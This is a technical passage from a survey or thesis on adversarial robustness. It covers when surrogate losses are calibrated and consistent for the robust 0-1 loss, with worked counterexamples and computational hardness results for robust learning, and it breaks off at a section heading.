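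They conclude that no continuous margin loss, convex or not, is consistent for the robust 0-1 loss of linear classifiers with weights of length 1. The result extends to the supremum loss of any continuous nonincreasing φ, because for linear classifiers that loss is also a continuous margin loss.

The theorem fixes γ, which leaves a gap in the proof. At a single radius, the circle example requires only φ(−γ) = φ(γ), which some useful losses satisfy. For example, the supremum ρ-margin loss equals 1 at every margin up to γ, and its average in the circle example is lowest at exactly π/4.

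A simpler example closes the gap in two or more dimensions. Suppose a share p of the data lies at (a, b) and the rest at (a, −b), all with label +1, where a is slightly above γ. The classifier (1, 0) has no robust error. For any classifier without robust error, both margins exceed γ and their sum is at most 2a, so both lie between γ and 2a − γ. Because φ is continuous, every such classifier's average loss approaches φ(γ) as a approaches γ.

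Turning θ towards (a, b) raises the margin of the larger group to r = √(a² + b²), and a suitable b makes r any chosen value between a and 1. There are two cases:

- If φ(r) < φ(γ) for some r between γ and 1, this classifier has a lower average loss than every robust one, provided that p is close enough to 1 and a close enough to γ. Minimising the loss then leads to robust errors on at least one group.
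- If φ(r) ≥ φ(γ) for every such r, the loss fails at a single input longer than γ, even if its label is certain. The non-robust score γ has a loss at least as low as any robust score, so the loss is not calibrated and cannot be consistent.

For γ = 0.1, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.11 is calibrated. Suppose 95% of the data lies at (0.101, 0.9) and 5% at (0.101, −0.9). Every classifier without robust error has an average loss above 0.07. But θ ≈ (0.11, 0.99) has an average loss of 0.05, because it misclassifies only the smaller group and gives the larger one a large margin. The robust 0-1 loss jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes γ, but a continuous loss hardly changes there, so being only just robust does little to lower a classifier's loss.

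### A perfectly robust classifier that most losses miss

In the circle example, even the best classifier is wrong half the time. Awasthi and colleagues also give an example in which a linear classifier has no robust error. With γ = 0.1, they spread the positive examples evenly along a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle and place the negative examples at the opposite points. The classifier θ = (1, 0) has a margin of 0.109 on every example, which is larger than γ.

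After the negative examples are moved to the opposite side, the mean of the data is about (0.109, 0.497). The hinge loss is lowest when θ points in this direction, at an almost vertical angle of 1.355 radians. This θ gives most of the segment large margins, but the margins at its lower end are too small, and the robust error is about 8%. The logistic loss is lowest at 1.334 and the sigmoid loss at 1.350, again with robust errors of nearly 8%. The ramp loss with a shift of 0.92 is calibrated at this radius, but it is lowest at the same θ as the hinge loss, because no margin near that θ is low enough to reach the ramp's flat part.

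The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.109 succeeds because its average is zero only if every margin is at least 0.109, which only the classifier (1, 0) achieves. In simulations by Awasthi and colleagues, its robust error falls towards zero as the sample grows, but the ramp loss's robust error does not.

This success depends on matching ρ to the data. With ρ = 0.5, the loss is still calibrated, but its minimum is at an angle of 1.16, where the robust error is about 6%.

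Awasthi and colleagues also include a convex loss that reaches zero, max(0, 0.05 − α). Its average is zero for a range of classifiers, including the one at angle π/6, which has a robust error of 1.1%. This happens because the kink is at half the perturbation radius, so the loss is zero at some non-robust margins. The loss max(0, 0.109 − α) is also convex, and its average is zero only at (1, 0). On this dataset, a convex loss with its kink in the right place does as well as the ρ-margin loss.

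### Two conditions that restore consistency

Awasthi and colleagues give two conditions that ensure minimisability for both the surrogate and the robust loss, so that a calibrated loss is consistent:

- some classifier in the class has zero robust error;
- some classifier in the class reaches the lowest surrogate risk attainable by any function at all.

Both follow from a chain of inequalities that holds for any margin loss:

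lowest risk over all functions ≤ average of the minimum conditional risks in the class ≤ lowest risk in the class.

If a classifier in the class reaches the first quantity, all three are equal, so minimisability holds for the surrogate. For the robust loss, the average of the minimum conditional risks lies between zero and the lowest robust error in the class, so it equals that error if the error is zero.

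The surrogate excess risk is then the average of the excesses at individual inputs. If it tends to zero, so does the probability of drawing an input whose excess is at least the tolerance δ. Calibration makes the robust excess small at all other inputs. The inputs that miss the tolerance add little to the robust excess risk, because they are rare and the robust loss is at most 1.

For a calibrated loss, the second condition is enough. A classifier that reaches the lowest surrogate risk over all functions has the minimum conditional surrogate risk at almost every input. By calibration, it also has the minimum conditional robust risk there, so minimisability holds for the robust loss. The dataset with two inputs is an example, although its lowest robust error is 25%. For the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.3, the classifier θ = (0.6, 0.8) gives the two inputs scores of 0.3 and 0.4, which are both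 optimal, so the loss is consistent on this dataset.

Awasthi and colleagues also allow the class to miss the lowest surrogate risk by s. Their guarantee then covers only classifiers whose excess surrogate risk is below δ − s, so it covers none if s is at least δ.

Without label noise, the lowest ρ-margin risk over all functions is zero. The second condition then requires a linear classifier with a margin of at least ρ on almost all the data. If one exists, we can bound the robust error directly, without calibration theory. Every example that is not robustly correct has a loss of at least 1 − γ/ρ, so the robust error is at most the average loss divided by 1 − γ/ρ. In the segments example, the robust error is at most about 12 times the average loss.

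### Supremum losses need a stricter condition

Awasthi and colleagues state a similar theorem for supremum losses. It assumes zero robust error in the class and a calibrated supremum loss, but it places the second condition on the original loss φ, without the adversary. These assumptions do not guarantee consistency. The earlier dataset, with 90% of the data at (0.11, 0.9) and 10% at (0.11, −0.9), is a counterexample. On this dataset, (1, 0) has no robust error at γ = 0.1, and its ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.11 is zero, so the assumptions hold. But its supremum ρ-margin loss is 0.91, and every classifier without robust error has a supremum loss of at least 0.8. A classifier that points towards the larger group has an average supremum loss of only 0.10, although it misclassifies the other 10% of the data.

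The proof fails because it applies the second condition at the perturbed inputs. These inputs can lie where there is no data, and a classifier that is optimal on the data need not be optimal there. The argument is sound if the supremum loss itself reaches its lowest possible risk within the class. This condition holds in the example when ρ = 0.01, because (1, 0) then has a supremum loss of zero.

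### Choosing between convex and calibrated losses

These results weaken the case for replacing convex losses with calibrated ones. If some linear classifier separates the data with a margin above γ, minimizing a convex hinge loss with a suitable kink also finds a robust classifier, and it avoids the flat regions where training on the ρ-margin loss can stop.

Calibrated losses have a clearer advantage when labels are noisy. On the dataset with two inputs, every nonincreasing convex loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, has a minimum at the non-robust θ = (0, 1), while the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.3 leads to an optimal classifier. The guarantee of an optimal classifier requires one weight vector to give the best possible score at almost every input. This is unlikely on real data, and it is hard to check because the best scores depend on the unknown label probabilities.

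A calibrated loss can still do well without a consistency guarantee. Bao and colleagues report in their corrigendum that on a synthetic dataset with flipped labels near the boundary, the excess robust error tended to zero for the ramp and sigmoid losses but not for the hinge or logistic loss. For linear classifiers, calibration is a reason to try a loss, but its robust error still has to be measured on the data.

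## When convex adversarial training is consistent over all classifiers

For a neural network or any other nonlinear classifier, the score at x no longer determines the supremum loss. Let m be the lowest score within γ of x and M the highest. If φ is nonincreasing, the adversary moves an example labelled +1 to where the score is m and an example labelled −1 to where it is M. The conditional supremum risk at x is therefore

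ηφ(m) + (1 − η)φ(−M).

If m is negative and M is positive, the adversary can cause an error for either label, so the robust risk at x is 1.

Convex losses are still inconsistent on some distributions when classifiers can be nonlinear. But if classifiers can be any function, convex losses are consistent on many distributions, and for data with a density, a known criterion determines which ones.

### Generalised linear models and neural networks

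Awasthi and colleagues first extend the negative theorem to generalised linear models with scores g(θ·x) + b, where θ has length 1, g is continuous and nondecreasing, and the intercept b lies between −G and G. If G is larger than both g(1 + γ) and −g(−1 − γ), no convex margin loss is calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss. Setting b = −g(θ·x) gives x a score of 0, which minimises any convex loss when η = 1/2. Moving x a distance γ along θ then cannot lower the score, and moving it the opposite way cannot raise it, so the adversary can reach the decision boundary.

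Their second result concerns the supremum loss of a nonincreasing convex φ. It is not calibrated over any class that contains the function 0 and also contains, for each input, one function that is positive on the whole ball around it and one that is negative there. To see why, let η = 1/2. Since M is at least m, φ(−M) is at least φ(−m), and so

½[φ(m) + φ(−M)] ≥ ½[φ(m) + φ(−m)] ≥ φ(0).

The zero function attains this minimum. Its robust risk is 1, because Awasthi and colleagues count a score of 0 as an error for both labels. A function that keeps one sign on the ball has a robust risk of 1/2.

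Neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, max(0, w·x), satisfy these assumptions for inputs with norm greater than γ. The result for networks does not depend on how one counts a score of 0. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, two hidden units can reproduce any linear function. In two or more dimensions, the linear functions include those with shrinking weights perpendicular to x, on which the supremum loss already failed.

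### Arbitrary functions

Meunier and colleagues require only that the classifier be measurable, a technical condition that makes averages well defined. The score can then be constant on the ball around x, so the lowest conditional supremum risk at x equals the lowest conditional risk without an adversary. Their negative result for convex losses has a near-converse. Suppose φ is nonincreasing, strictly decreasing near 0 and calibrated for ordinary classification. If a score of 0 does not minimise the conditional risk at η = 1/2, the supremum loss is uniformly calibrated for the robust 0-1 loss.

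This would be enough for consistency in ordinary classification, but not with an adversary, because the balls around nearby inputs overlap and even an unrestricted classifier cannot treat each input separately. Suppose half the data lies at 0 with label −1 and half at 1.5γ with label +1. For either input alone, some classifier has no robust error. But the point 0.75γ lies in the balls around both inputs, and whichever label the classifier gives it, the adversary can move the input with the other label there and cause an error. The lowest possible robust error is therefore 50%, although the minimum conditional risks average 0.

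Meunier and colleagues conjectured that certain shifted losses, including the shifted sigmoid, are nevertheless consistent, but could not prove it.

### The exact condition for consistency on every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settled the question. They consider losses that are continuous, nonnegative and nonincreasing and that tend to 0 for large margins. Let L(η) be the lowest value of ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) over all scores α. Adversarial training with φ is consistent for every distribution if and only if

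L(1/2) < φ(0).

When both labels are equally likely, some score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of its values at any score and at the negative of that score is at least its value at 0.

| Loss | φ(0) | L(1/2) | Consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
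| Sigmoid, shifted by 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.5 | yes |
| Ramp, shifted by 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

The ρ-margin loss averages 1/2 at any score with absolute value at least ρ. The shifted sigmoid approaches the same average as the score grows, but its value at a score of 0 is above 1/2 because of the shift.

The condition does not involve γ, unlike the criterion for linear classifiers. In the linear case, scores were at most 1 in absolute value, and for small γ the ramp loss needed a shift close to 1. When scores can be arbitrarily large, any positive shift is enough.

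For the ρ-margin loss, consistency has a short proof. The supremum ρ-margin loss is never below the robust 0-1 loss, and the two are equal for a classifier whose only scores are ρ and −ρ. The lowest supremum risk is therefore the same as the lowest robust error, which gives

excess robust error ≤ excess supremum ρ-margin risk

for every classifier and every distribution. The argument needs classifiers that can jump from −ρ to ρ, which linear classifiers cannot do.

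In the general proof, the adversary acts before the learner instead of after. The adversary moves every example by at most γ, and the learner then chooses a classifier for the moved data, which is not attacked again. A minimax theorem states that the lowest robust error equals the lowest ordinary error after the most damaging attack of this kind. The same holds for the supremum risk and the ordinary surrogate risk. Let η\* be the label probability in the data after an optimal attack.

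A classifier that nearly minimises the supremum risk must also nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. Frank and Niles-Weed show that L(1/2) < φ(0) holds exactly when the best scores stay at least a fixed distance from 0, whatever the value of η\*. For the ρ-margin loss, this distance is ρ. If the classifier gives a clearly positive score to an attacked point but a negative score to another point within the adversary's reach, the supremum loss is noticeably higher than the loss at the attacked point, so the classifier's risk is not close to the minimum. With a convex loss, the best score at η\* = 1/2 can be 0, and a change of sign then barely raises the loss.

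### A counterexample on a ball

Suppose both labels are equally common and the inputs of each class are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius γ. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a robust error of 50%, and no classifier can do better, because the label is independent of the input.

Another classifier scores −1/n at the centre of the ball and 1/n everywhere else. Every input is within γ of the centre, so the adversary can move any example labelled +1 there and have it misclassified. An example labelled −1 is already misclassified almost everywhere. The robust error is therefore 100% for every n. But the adversary cannot push the margin below −1/n for either label, so the supremum risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is the lowest possible risk.

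With the logistic loss, the supremum risk is 0.744 for n = 10, 0.698 for n = 100 and 0.6936 for n = 1000, and the minimum is 0.6931. The risk approaches its minimum as n grows, but the robust error does not fall. With the ρ-margin loss, the same classifiers have a supremum risk of 1, which is at least 1/2 above the minimum, because a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* presents the example in this form. Frank and Niles-Weed, who adapted it from Meunier and colleagues, use a ball of radius γ/2, so the adversary can move any input to any other. The example does not need the isolated point at the centre, because a linear function with tiny weights and a boundary through the centre fails in the same way.

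With an adversary, checking only the classifiers that attain the minimum exactly can miss such failures, though Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this check is enough in ordinary classification. In this example, the function 0 attains the minimum supremum risk, and if a score of 0 counts as a prediction of −1, its robust error is the optimal 50%. The failure appears only in classifiers that approach the minimum without reaching it, which are the only kind that training produces.

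### Uniqueness of the best robust classifier

The counterexample uses data from which nothing can be learned. For data with a density, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* characterises the distributions on which convex losses fail. Its criterion concerns adversarial Bayes classifiers, which have the lowest possible robust error. At least one always exists, but there may be several.

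*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) describes a classifier by the set of inputs it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A and B are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. This means that the points on which A and B disagree can be relabeled in any pattern without raising the robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

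The theorem applies to convex losses, such as the hinge and logistic losses, that are consistent for ordinary classification and meet the assumptions of Frank and Niles-Weed. When the data distribution has a density, adversarial training with such a loss is consistent if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

On the ball, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal. The classifier that predicts +1 everywhere except at the centre lies between them, but its robust error is 100%. The two optimal classifiers are therefore not equivalent, so convex losses are not consistent here.

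Convex losses can be consistent even when optimal robust classifiers disagree on some points. In one of Frank's examples, 10% of the data is labelled −1 and spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 on a line. The rest is labelled +1 and spread evenly on both sides, out to −1 and 1. For γ = 0.2, it is optimal to predict +1 everywhere, with a robust error of 10%. Predicting −1 on any part of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 gives the same robust error, because the adversary can move every point labelled −1 out of the interval but can't move any point labelled +1 into it. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy, so convex losses are consistent for this distribution. The choice still affects ordinary error, which is 10% if the classifier always predicts +1 and 8% if it predicts −1 on the whole interval.

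Frank also gives a simpler test for data with a density. Uniqueness holds exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers have the same robust error on the examples labelled −1, or equivalently on those labelled +1. This condition fails on the ball, because one constant classifier misclassifies every −1 example and the other misclassifies every +1 example. Uniqueness also means that some optimal attack leaves no data with η\* exactly 1/2.

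### Two normal distributions

Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line with standard deviation 1, the negative class with mean −1 and the positive class with mean 1. A classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at 0 has a robust error of 16% for γ = 0, 31% for γ = 0.5 and 46% for γ = 0.9. The error reaches 50% at γ = 1, the same as for a constant prediction, and 58% at γ = 1.2.

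Frank proves that when γ is less than half the distance between the means, the classifier that switches at their midpoint is the only optimal one, up to degeneracy, so convex adversarial training is consistent. For larger γ, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, so the optimal classifier is no longer unique. When γ is at least 1, the adversary can move both classes onto the same normal distribution, where every input has η\* = 1/2. As in the ball example, classifiers with tiny scores of varying sign can then approach the minimum of a convex loss with a robust error of up to 100%. However, no classifier in this range does better than a constant guess, so there is little to learn.

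These overlapping distributions violate the Massart condition, so convex losses can be consistent without it when classifiers are unrestricted.

If the two normal distributions have the same mean but different variances, uniqueness holds for every γ. Frank also gives an example, with one class twice as common as the other, in which uniqueness fails only at γ = √(3/2) − 1 ≈ 0.22. At that radius, the best classifier with one switch and a constant classifier have the same robust error. Frank observes that when the classes are not equally common, uniqueness often fails only at a few values of γ.

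These results rely on a method that works for data on a line. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the positive and negative examples, each scaled by how common its class is. Moving a switch from −1 to +1 slightly to the right from a point a adds robust errors on positive examples near a + γ and removes errors on negative examples near a − γ. At an optimal switch these changes must balance, so

p₁(a + γ) = p₀(a − γ)

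wherever the densities are continuous. A similar equation holds for switches from +1 to −1. Frank proves that every adversarial Bayes classifier on a line is equivalent to one whose switches are more than 2γ apart, so it suffices to solve these equations and compare the resulting classifiers. There is no general method of this kind for more dimensions, and nobody knows which conditions on well-behaved data guarantee uniqueness, even for small γ.

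### Low noise in the original data is not enough

Frank's most troubling example has only moderate label noise. The inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with η = 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and η = 3/4 for inputs above 0, so the Massart condition holds with ξ = 1/2. Without an adversary, the best classifier switches its prediction at 0 and has 25% error.

For γ = 0.1, any switch between −0.1 and 0.1 is optimal, with a robust error of 32.5%, because both densities in the balance equation equal 3/8 throughout this range. But these classifiers make different errors. With a switch at −0.1, robust errors on negative examples make up 20% of the data and those on positive examples 12.5%. With a switch at 0.1, these shares are reversed. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore not unique up to degeneracy, and Frank shows the same for every γ > 0.

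The effect on the hinge loss is easy to calculate. Consider a classifier with these scores:

- −1 below −0.1;
- 1/n between −0.1 and 0;
- −1/n between 0 and 0.1;
- 1 above 0.1.

Its average supremum hinge loss is 0.65 + 0.15/n, which approaches the minimum of 0.65 as n grows. But the small scores have the wrong signs, so the adversary can cause errors on positive examples up to 0.2 and on negative examples down to −0.2. The robust error is 40% for every n, while the optimum is 32.5%.

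The attack causes this by creating inputs that are equally likely to have either label, which the original data doesn't have. The adversary can move positive examples between 0 and 0.2 down by 0.1, and negative examples between −0.2 and 0 up by 0.1. Both groups have the same density and land between −0.1 and 0.1, where η\* is then 1/2. The logistic loss behaves similarly, since its best score at these points is 0.

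The scores in this example can still produce an optimal classifier with a different threshold. Predicting +1 only for scores above 1/n moves the switch to 0.1 and lowers the robust error to 32.5%. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* notes that Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in 2023, assuming that the threshold can be chosen instead of fixed at 0.

### How fast the robust error falls

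Consistency alone does not establish how small the excess surrogate risk must be. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives bounds for unrestricted classifiers in three situations.

The simplest case is data on which some classifier has no robust error, as when the two classes are more than 2γ apart. The lowest supremum risk is then 0 for losses that tend to 0, and every robust error costs at least φ(0). Hence

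robust error ≤ supremum risk / φ(0).

The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss and 1.44 for the logistic loss. Meunier and colleagues had already proved consistency in this case.

The second bound allows label noise but requires the Massart condition for the attacked data. If some optimal attack on the surrogate risk leaves |2η\* − 1| ≥ ξ almost everywhere, then

excess robust error ≤ K · excess supremum risk,

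where K = 2.618 / [φ(0) − L((1 + ξ)/2)]. The number 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2. Without an adversary, the corresponding bound has 1 in its place.

| ξ | K for the hinge loss | K for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 520 |

When ξ = 0.5, guaranteeing a robust error within one percentage point of the optimum requires a supremum risk within 0.0019 of its minimum for the hinge loss and within 0.0005 for the logistic loss.

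The proof handles the small scores that cause the failure on the ball. Suppose an optimal attack moves a positive example from x to x′, and the classifier is correct at x′ but wrong at some other point within γ of x. Choose a score β > 0. If the score at x′ is at least β, the supremum loss at x exceeds the loss at x′ by at least φ(0) − φ(β). If the score at x′ is between 0 and β, the conditional risk there is at least φ(β), which is too high because η\* is not close to 1/2. In both cases, the robust error adds at least a fixed amount to the surrogate risk. The number 2.618 comes from choosing β so that the two cases give the same bound.

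A small change to Frank's example makes this bound apply. The label probabilities stay at 1/4 and 3/4, but an empty strip of width at least 2γ now separates the two halves. The adversary can no longer mix the halves, and an optimal attack leaves the data where it is. The attacked data satisfies the condition with ξ = 0.5, so convex adversarial training is consistent. In general, it is not known which properties of the original data ensure low noise after an optimal attack.

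The third bound covers convex losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if η\* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. It depends on how much of the attacked data has η\* within a distance u of 1/2. Let H(u) be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below this share. For the hinge loss with a supremum excess of z, set u = z/6. Then, for small z,

excess robust error ≤ 6u + 6√(2e · H(u) · ln(1/(2H(u)))).

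For other losses, u is a less favourable function of z. Uniqueness ensures that H(u) tends to 0 as u does, so the bound also tends to 0.

The bound is weak in practice. Take two equally common normal distributions with means −0.7 and 0.7 and standard deviation 1, and let γ = 0.2. An optimal attack moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5, and H(u) is then at most about 2.8u. The bound guarantees a robust error within ten percentage points of the optimum only if the supremum hinge risk is within about 0.00001 of its minimum. As γ approaches half the distance between the means, more of the attacked data has η\* near 1/2, and the guarantee disappears. The paper attributes the factor 1/6 in u to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

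### Why these bounds do not contradict the negative results

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* considers bounds of the form

excess robust error ≤ f(excess supremum risk),

where f is nondecreasing and the bound must hold for every distribution and every classifier in a given class. The class must contain the function 0 and, for at least one input, both a function that is positive on the whole ball around it and one that is negative there. For a supremum convex loss, f must then be at least 1/2 everywhere, even at 0. Such a bound is useless, because it allows an excess robust error of 50% after perfect minimisation.

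The proof needs only one distribution, with all the data at such an input and both labels equally likely. The function 0 minimises the supremum risk for this distribution. Its excess robust error is 1/2 if a score of 0 counts as an error for both labels. The bounds for convex losses in the previous section exclude this distribution. They either require little noise after an optimal attack or depend on H, which varies from one distribution to another. No single function f could replace them all, because on the ball the excess robust error stays at 1/2 while the supremum excess tends to 0.

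The thesis proves the same negative result for the plain sigmoid loss. The supremum sigmoid loss was calibrated earlier for linear classifiers with weights of length 1, but that class does not contain the zero function. Once the weights can shrink to 0, a classifier's scores can be arbitrarily small everywhere, and the sigmoid loses its advantage.

A second apparent conflict concerns the Massart condition. The thesis's linear bounds for the supremum hinge loss require only the original data to satisfy this condition. The original data in Frank's example does satisfy it, yet the hinge loss is not consistent there. The two results are compatible because the thesis's bounds include minimisability gaps. A minimisability gap is the lowest risk in the class minus the average of the minimum conditional risks.

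In Frank's example, the minimum conditional risks average 0.25 for the robust loss and 0.5 for the supremum hinge loss. At each input, the excess conditional robust risk is at most 1.5 times the excess conditional hinge risk. Averaging over inputs gives

robust error − 0.25 ≤ 1.5 · (supremum hinge risk − 0.5).

This inequality holds for every classifier. But because the balls around different inputs overlap, no classifier has a supremum hinge risk below 0.65. Even at that minimum, the inequality guarantees only that the robust error is at most 47.5%. This allows both the optimal error of 32.5% and the 40% error of the classifier with the wrong signs. A linear bound with a positive gap therefore does not imply consistency.

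For the supremum ρ-margin loss, the thesis proves linear bounds without any noise condition for linear models with an intercept and for networks with one hidden layer. If the class allows large enough scores, the excess robust error is at most the excess supremum risk plus the surrogate's minimisability gap. When classifiers are unrestricted, the excess supremum risk alone bounds the excess robust error. For a restricted class, the gap must also be small, which depends on how well the class can approximate a function that jumps between −ρ and ρ at the right places.

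## What Bubeck, Diakonikolas and coauthors proved about robust learning

Bao and colleagues proved that no convex margin loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. Calibration concerns where the minimum of a loss lies, and assumes that training can reach it. Sébastien Bubeck, Ilias Diakonikolas and their coauthors proved results about what an algorithm can find in reasonable time, and how far its error is from the best possible. Several of their results hold whatever loss the algorithm minimises, so they limit calibrated losses as much as convex ones.

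### A task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, or finding one takes too much data, or it takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They show that the third explanation is possible by constructing a classification task with these properties (Yin Tat Lee joined them as an author of the 2019 conference version):

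- a linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, and standard algorithms find it quickly;
- a number of examples proportional to the dimension d is enough to determine a robust classifier;
- no efficient algorithm of a very common type can find a robust classifier, even for a tiny perturbation radius.

The common type of algorithm uses statistical queries. It submits a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, without access to individual examples. About T/τ² examples are enough to simulate T queries. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent all fit this model, but nearest-neighbour classification does not. Gradient-based adversarial training also fits, since it uses the data only through average gradients.

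The construction starts with two distributions on a line, A and B. Both have the same first m moments (the averages of t, t², ..., t^m) as the standard normal distribution. But A is concentrated near one set of points and B near another, with gaps of order 1/√m between the two sets. Bubeck and colleagues then pick k hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Inputs of the first class follow A along each hidden direction, and inputs of the second class follow B. Both classes follow the standard normal distribution in all other directions.

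Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, because the gaps in k directions combine to a distance of order √(k/m). A learner who doesn't know them must search among exponentially many nearly orthogonal possibilities. Because the moments match, each query distinguishes the classes for only a tiny share of these possibilities. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

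At this stage the task is hard even without an adversary. Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. A linear classifier can then separate the classes using that coordinate alone. But an adversary with a radius above ρ can set the coordinate to 0 in every example, so a classifier robust to this adversary would have to solve the original task.

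A learner can get enough data to choose a good classifier from a finite list, because the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and here that logarithm is at most of order d. The learner could compute the robust error of every classifier on the list and keep the best, but that would take exponential time.

Changing the loss does not help with this task, because the lower bound covers every statistical query algorithm. But the result does not apply directly to robust halfspaces. A robust classifier for the task has to determine which of two interleaved sets the hidden coordinates lie near, and no halfspace does much better than chance once the adversary has erased the extra coordinate.

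The task is also artificial. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable consequence of limited computation, and they say the most important open question for this thesis is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions. They believe, but have not proved, that their task is hard for all algorithms, not only those that use statistical queries.

Other work has found hardness in more familiar classes. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020), Montasser, Goel and colleagues describe a result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan on classifiers that predict the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Ordinary learning is efficient for this class when some classifier makes no errors, but robust learning under maximum-norm perturbations is intractable even when some classifier has no robust error. Montasser and colleagues also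 summarise *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), which found that conjunctions on n-bit inputs are robustly learnable if the adversary can flip on the order of log n bits, but not if it can flip more, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task on which small successful perturbations exist, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot find them unless standard cryptographic assumptions fail. Linear classifiers don't have this protection, because an explicit formula gives the worst perturbation.

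### Halfspaces under arbitrary label noise

By the shift identity, a halfspace makes a robust error on an example exactly when its margin on that example is at most γ, so learning a robust halfspace is the old problem of learning a halfspace with a margin. OPT denotes the lowest robust error of any halfspace at radius γ. The labels may relate to the inputs in any way, which is called arbitrary or agnostic label noise.

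Getting within any small ε of OPT is computationally intractable, so Diakonikolas and colleagues relax the goal in their 2020 paper on agnostic noise. They measure the learner's robust error at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9γ, and let it exceed OPT by a constant factor, such as 1.1. If the best halfspace has a robust error of 10% at γ = 0.1, the learner must find one with an error of at most about 11% at radius 0.09. They consider only proper learners, which must output a halfspace.

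For these two relaxations, the running times are as follows, where "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial:

| Perturbation norm | Time that suffices | Time that a proper learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2^(O(1/γ²)) · poly(d/ε) | about 2^(1/γ²), up to lower-order terms in the exponent |
| Maximum | d^(O(1/γ²)) · poly(1/ε) | d to a power of order 1/γ² |

For fixed γ, the algorithm for the Euclidean norm runs in polynomial time, and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on γ. Under the maximum norm, the degree grows like 1/γ². Halving γ roughly quadruples the exponent of d, so the problem quickly becomes infeasible in high dimensions.

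This difference comes from the mistake bound of the algorithm's online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its halfspace after each mistake. If some halfspace classifies the whole sequence with margin γ, known online learners make at most M mistakes, where M is of order 1/γ² for the Euclidean norm and (log d)/γ² for the maximum norm. An example counts as a mistake if its margin under the learner's current halfspace is at most 0.9γ.

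With noisy labels no halfspace fits all the data, so the algorithm repeatedly picks a random example that the current halfspace fails to classify robustly and gives it to the online learner. If the current error is above (1 + δ)·OPT, the best halfspace gets at least a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of these candidates right. If every pick is one that the best halfspace gets right, the learner makes at most M mistakes, so it must reach an error of at most (1 + δ)·OPT within M picks. This happens with probability roughly δ^M, up to constants in the exponent, so the algorithm makes about (1/δ)^M attempts and keeps the best halfspace it finds. With M of order (log d)/γ², the number of attempts is a power of d.

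Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the Euclidean lower bound in an earlier paper, from 2019. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time subexponential in the number of variables. (3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables.) They convert a 3SAT formula with n variables into a dataset on which a good halfspace has a margin of order 1/√n. A learner with running time 2^((1/γ)^1.99) would then solve the formula in time of about 2^(n^0.995), which would contradict the hypothesis. The bound holds for every constant approximation factor, even for learners that only need a low ordinary error compared with OPT.

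The lower bound for the maximum norm is narrower. It assumes a stronger hypothesis, Gap-ETH, under which even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable takes exponential time. It covers approximation factors below 2 and only a small reduction of the radius. An open problem in the 2020 paper is whether a learner could be much faster if it had to be robust only at, say, a tenth of the radius.

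Learners that may output something other than a halfspace can be faster. The 2019 paper cites algorithms that run in time about 2^(1/γ) instead of 2^(1/γ²) for the Euclidean margin, when the goal is a low ordinary error. One of them solves a convex problem in an expanded set of features, so convexity does not by itself prevent this kind of learning. These algorithms need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ, whereas the proper learner needs only about 1/(ε²γ²).

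### What a convex loss achieves in polynomial time

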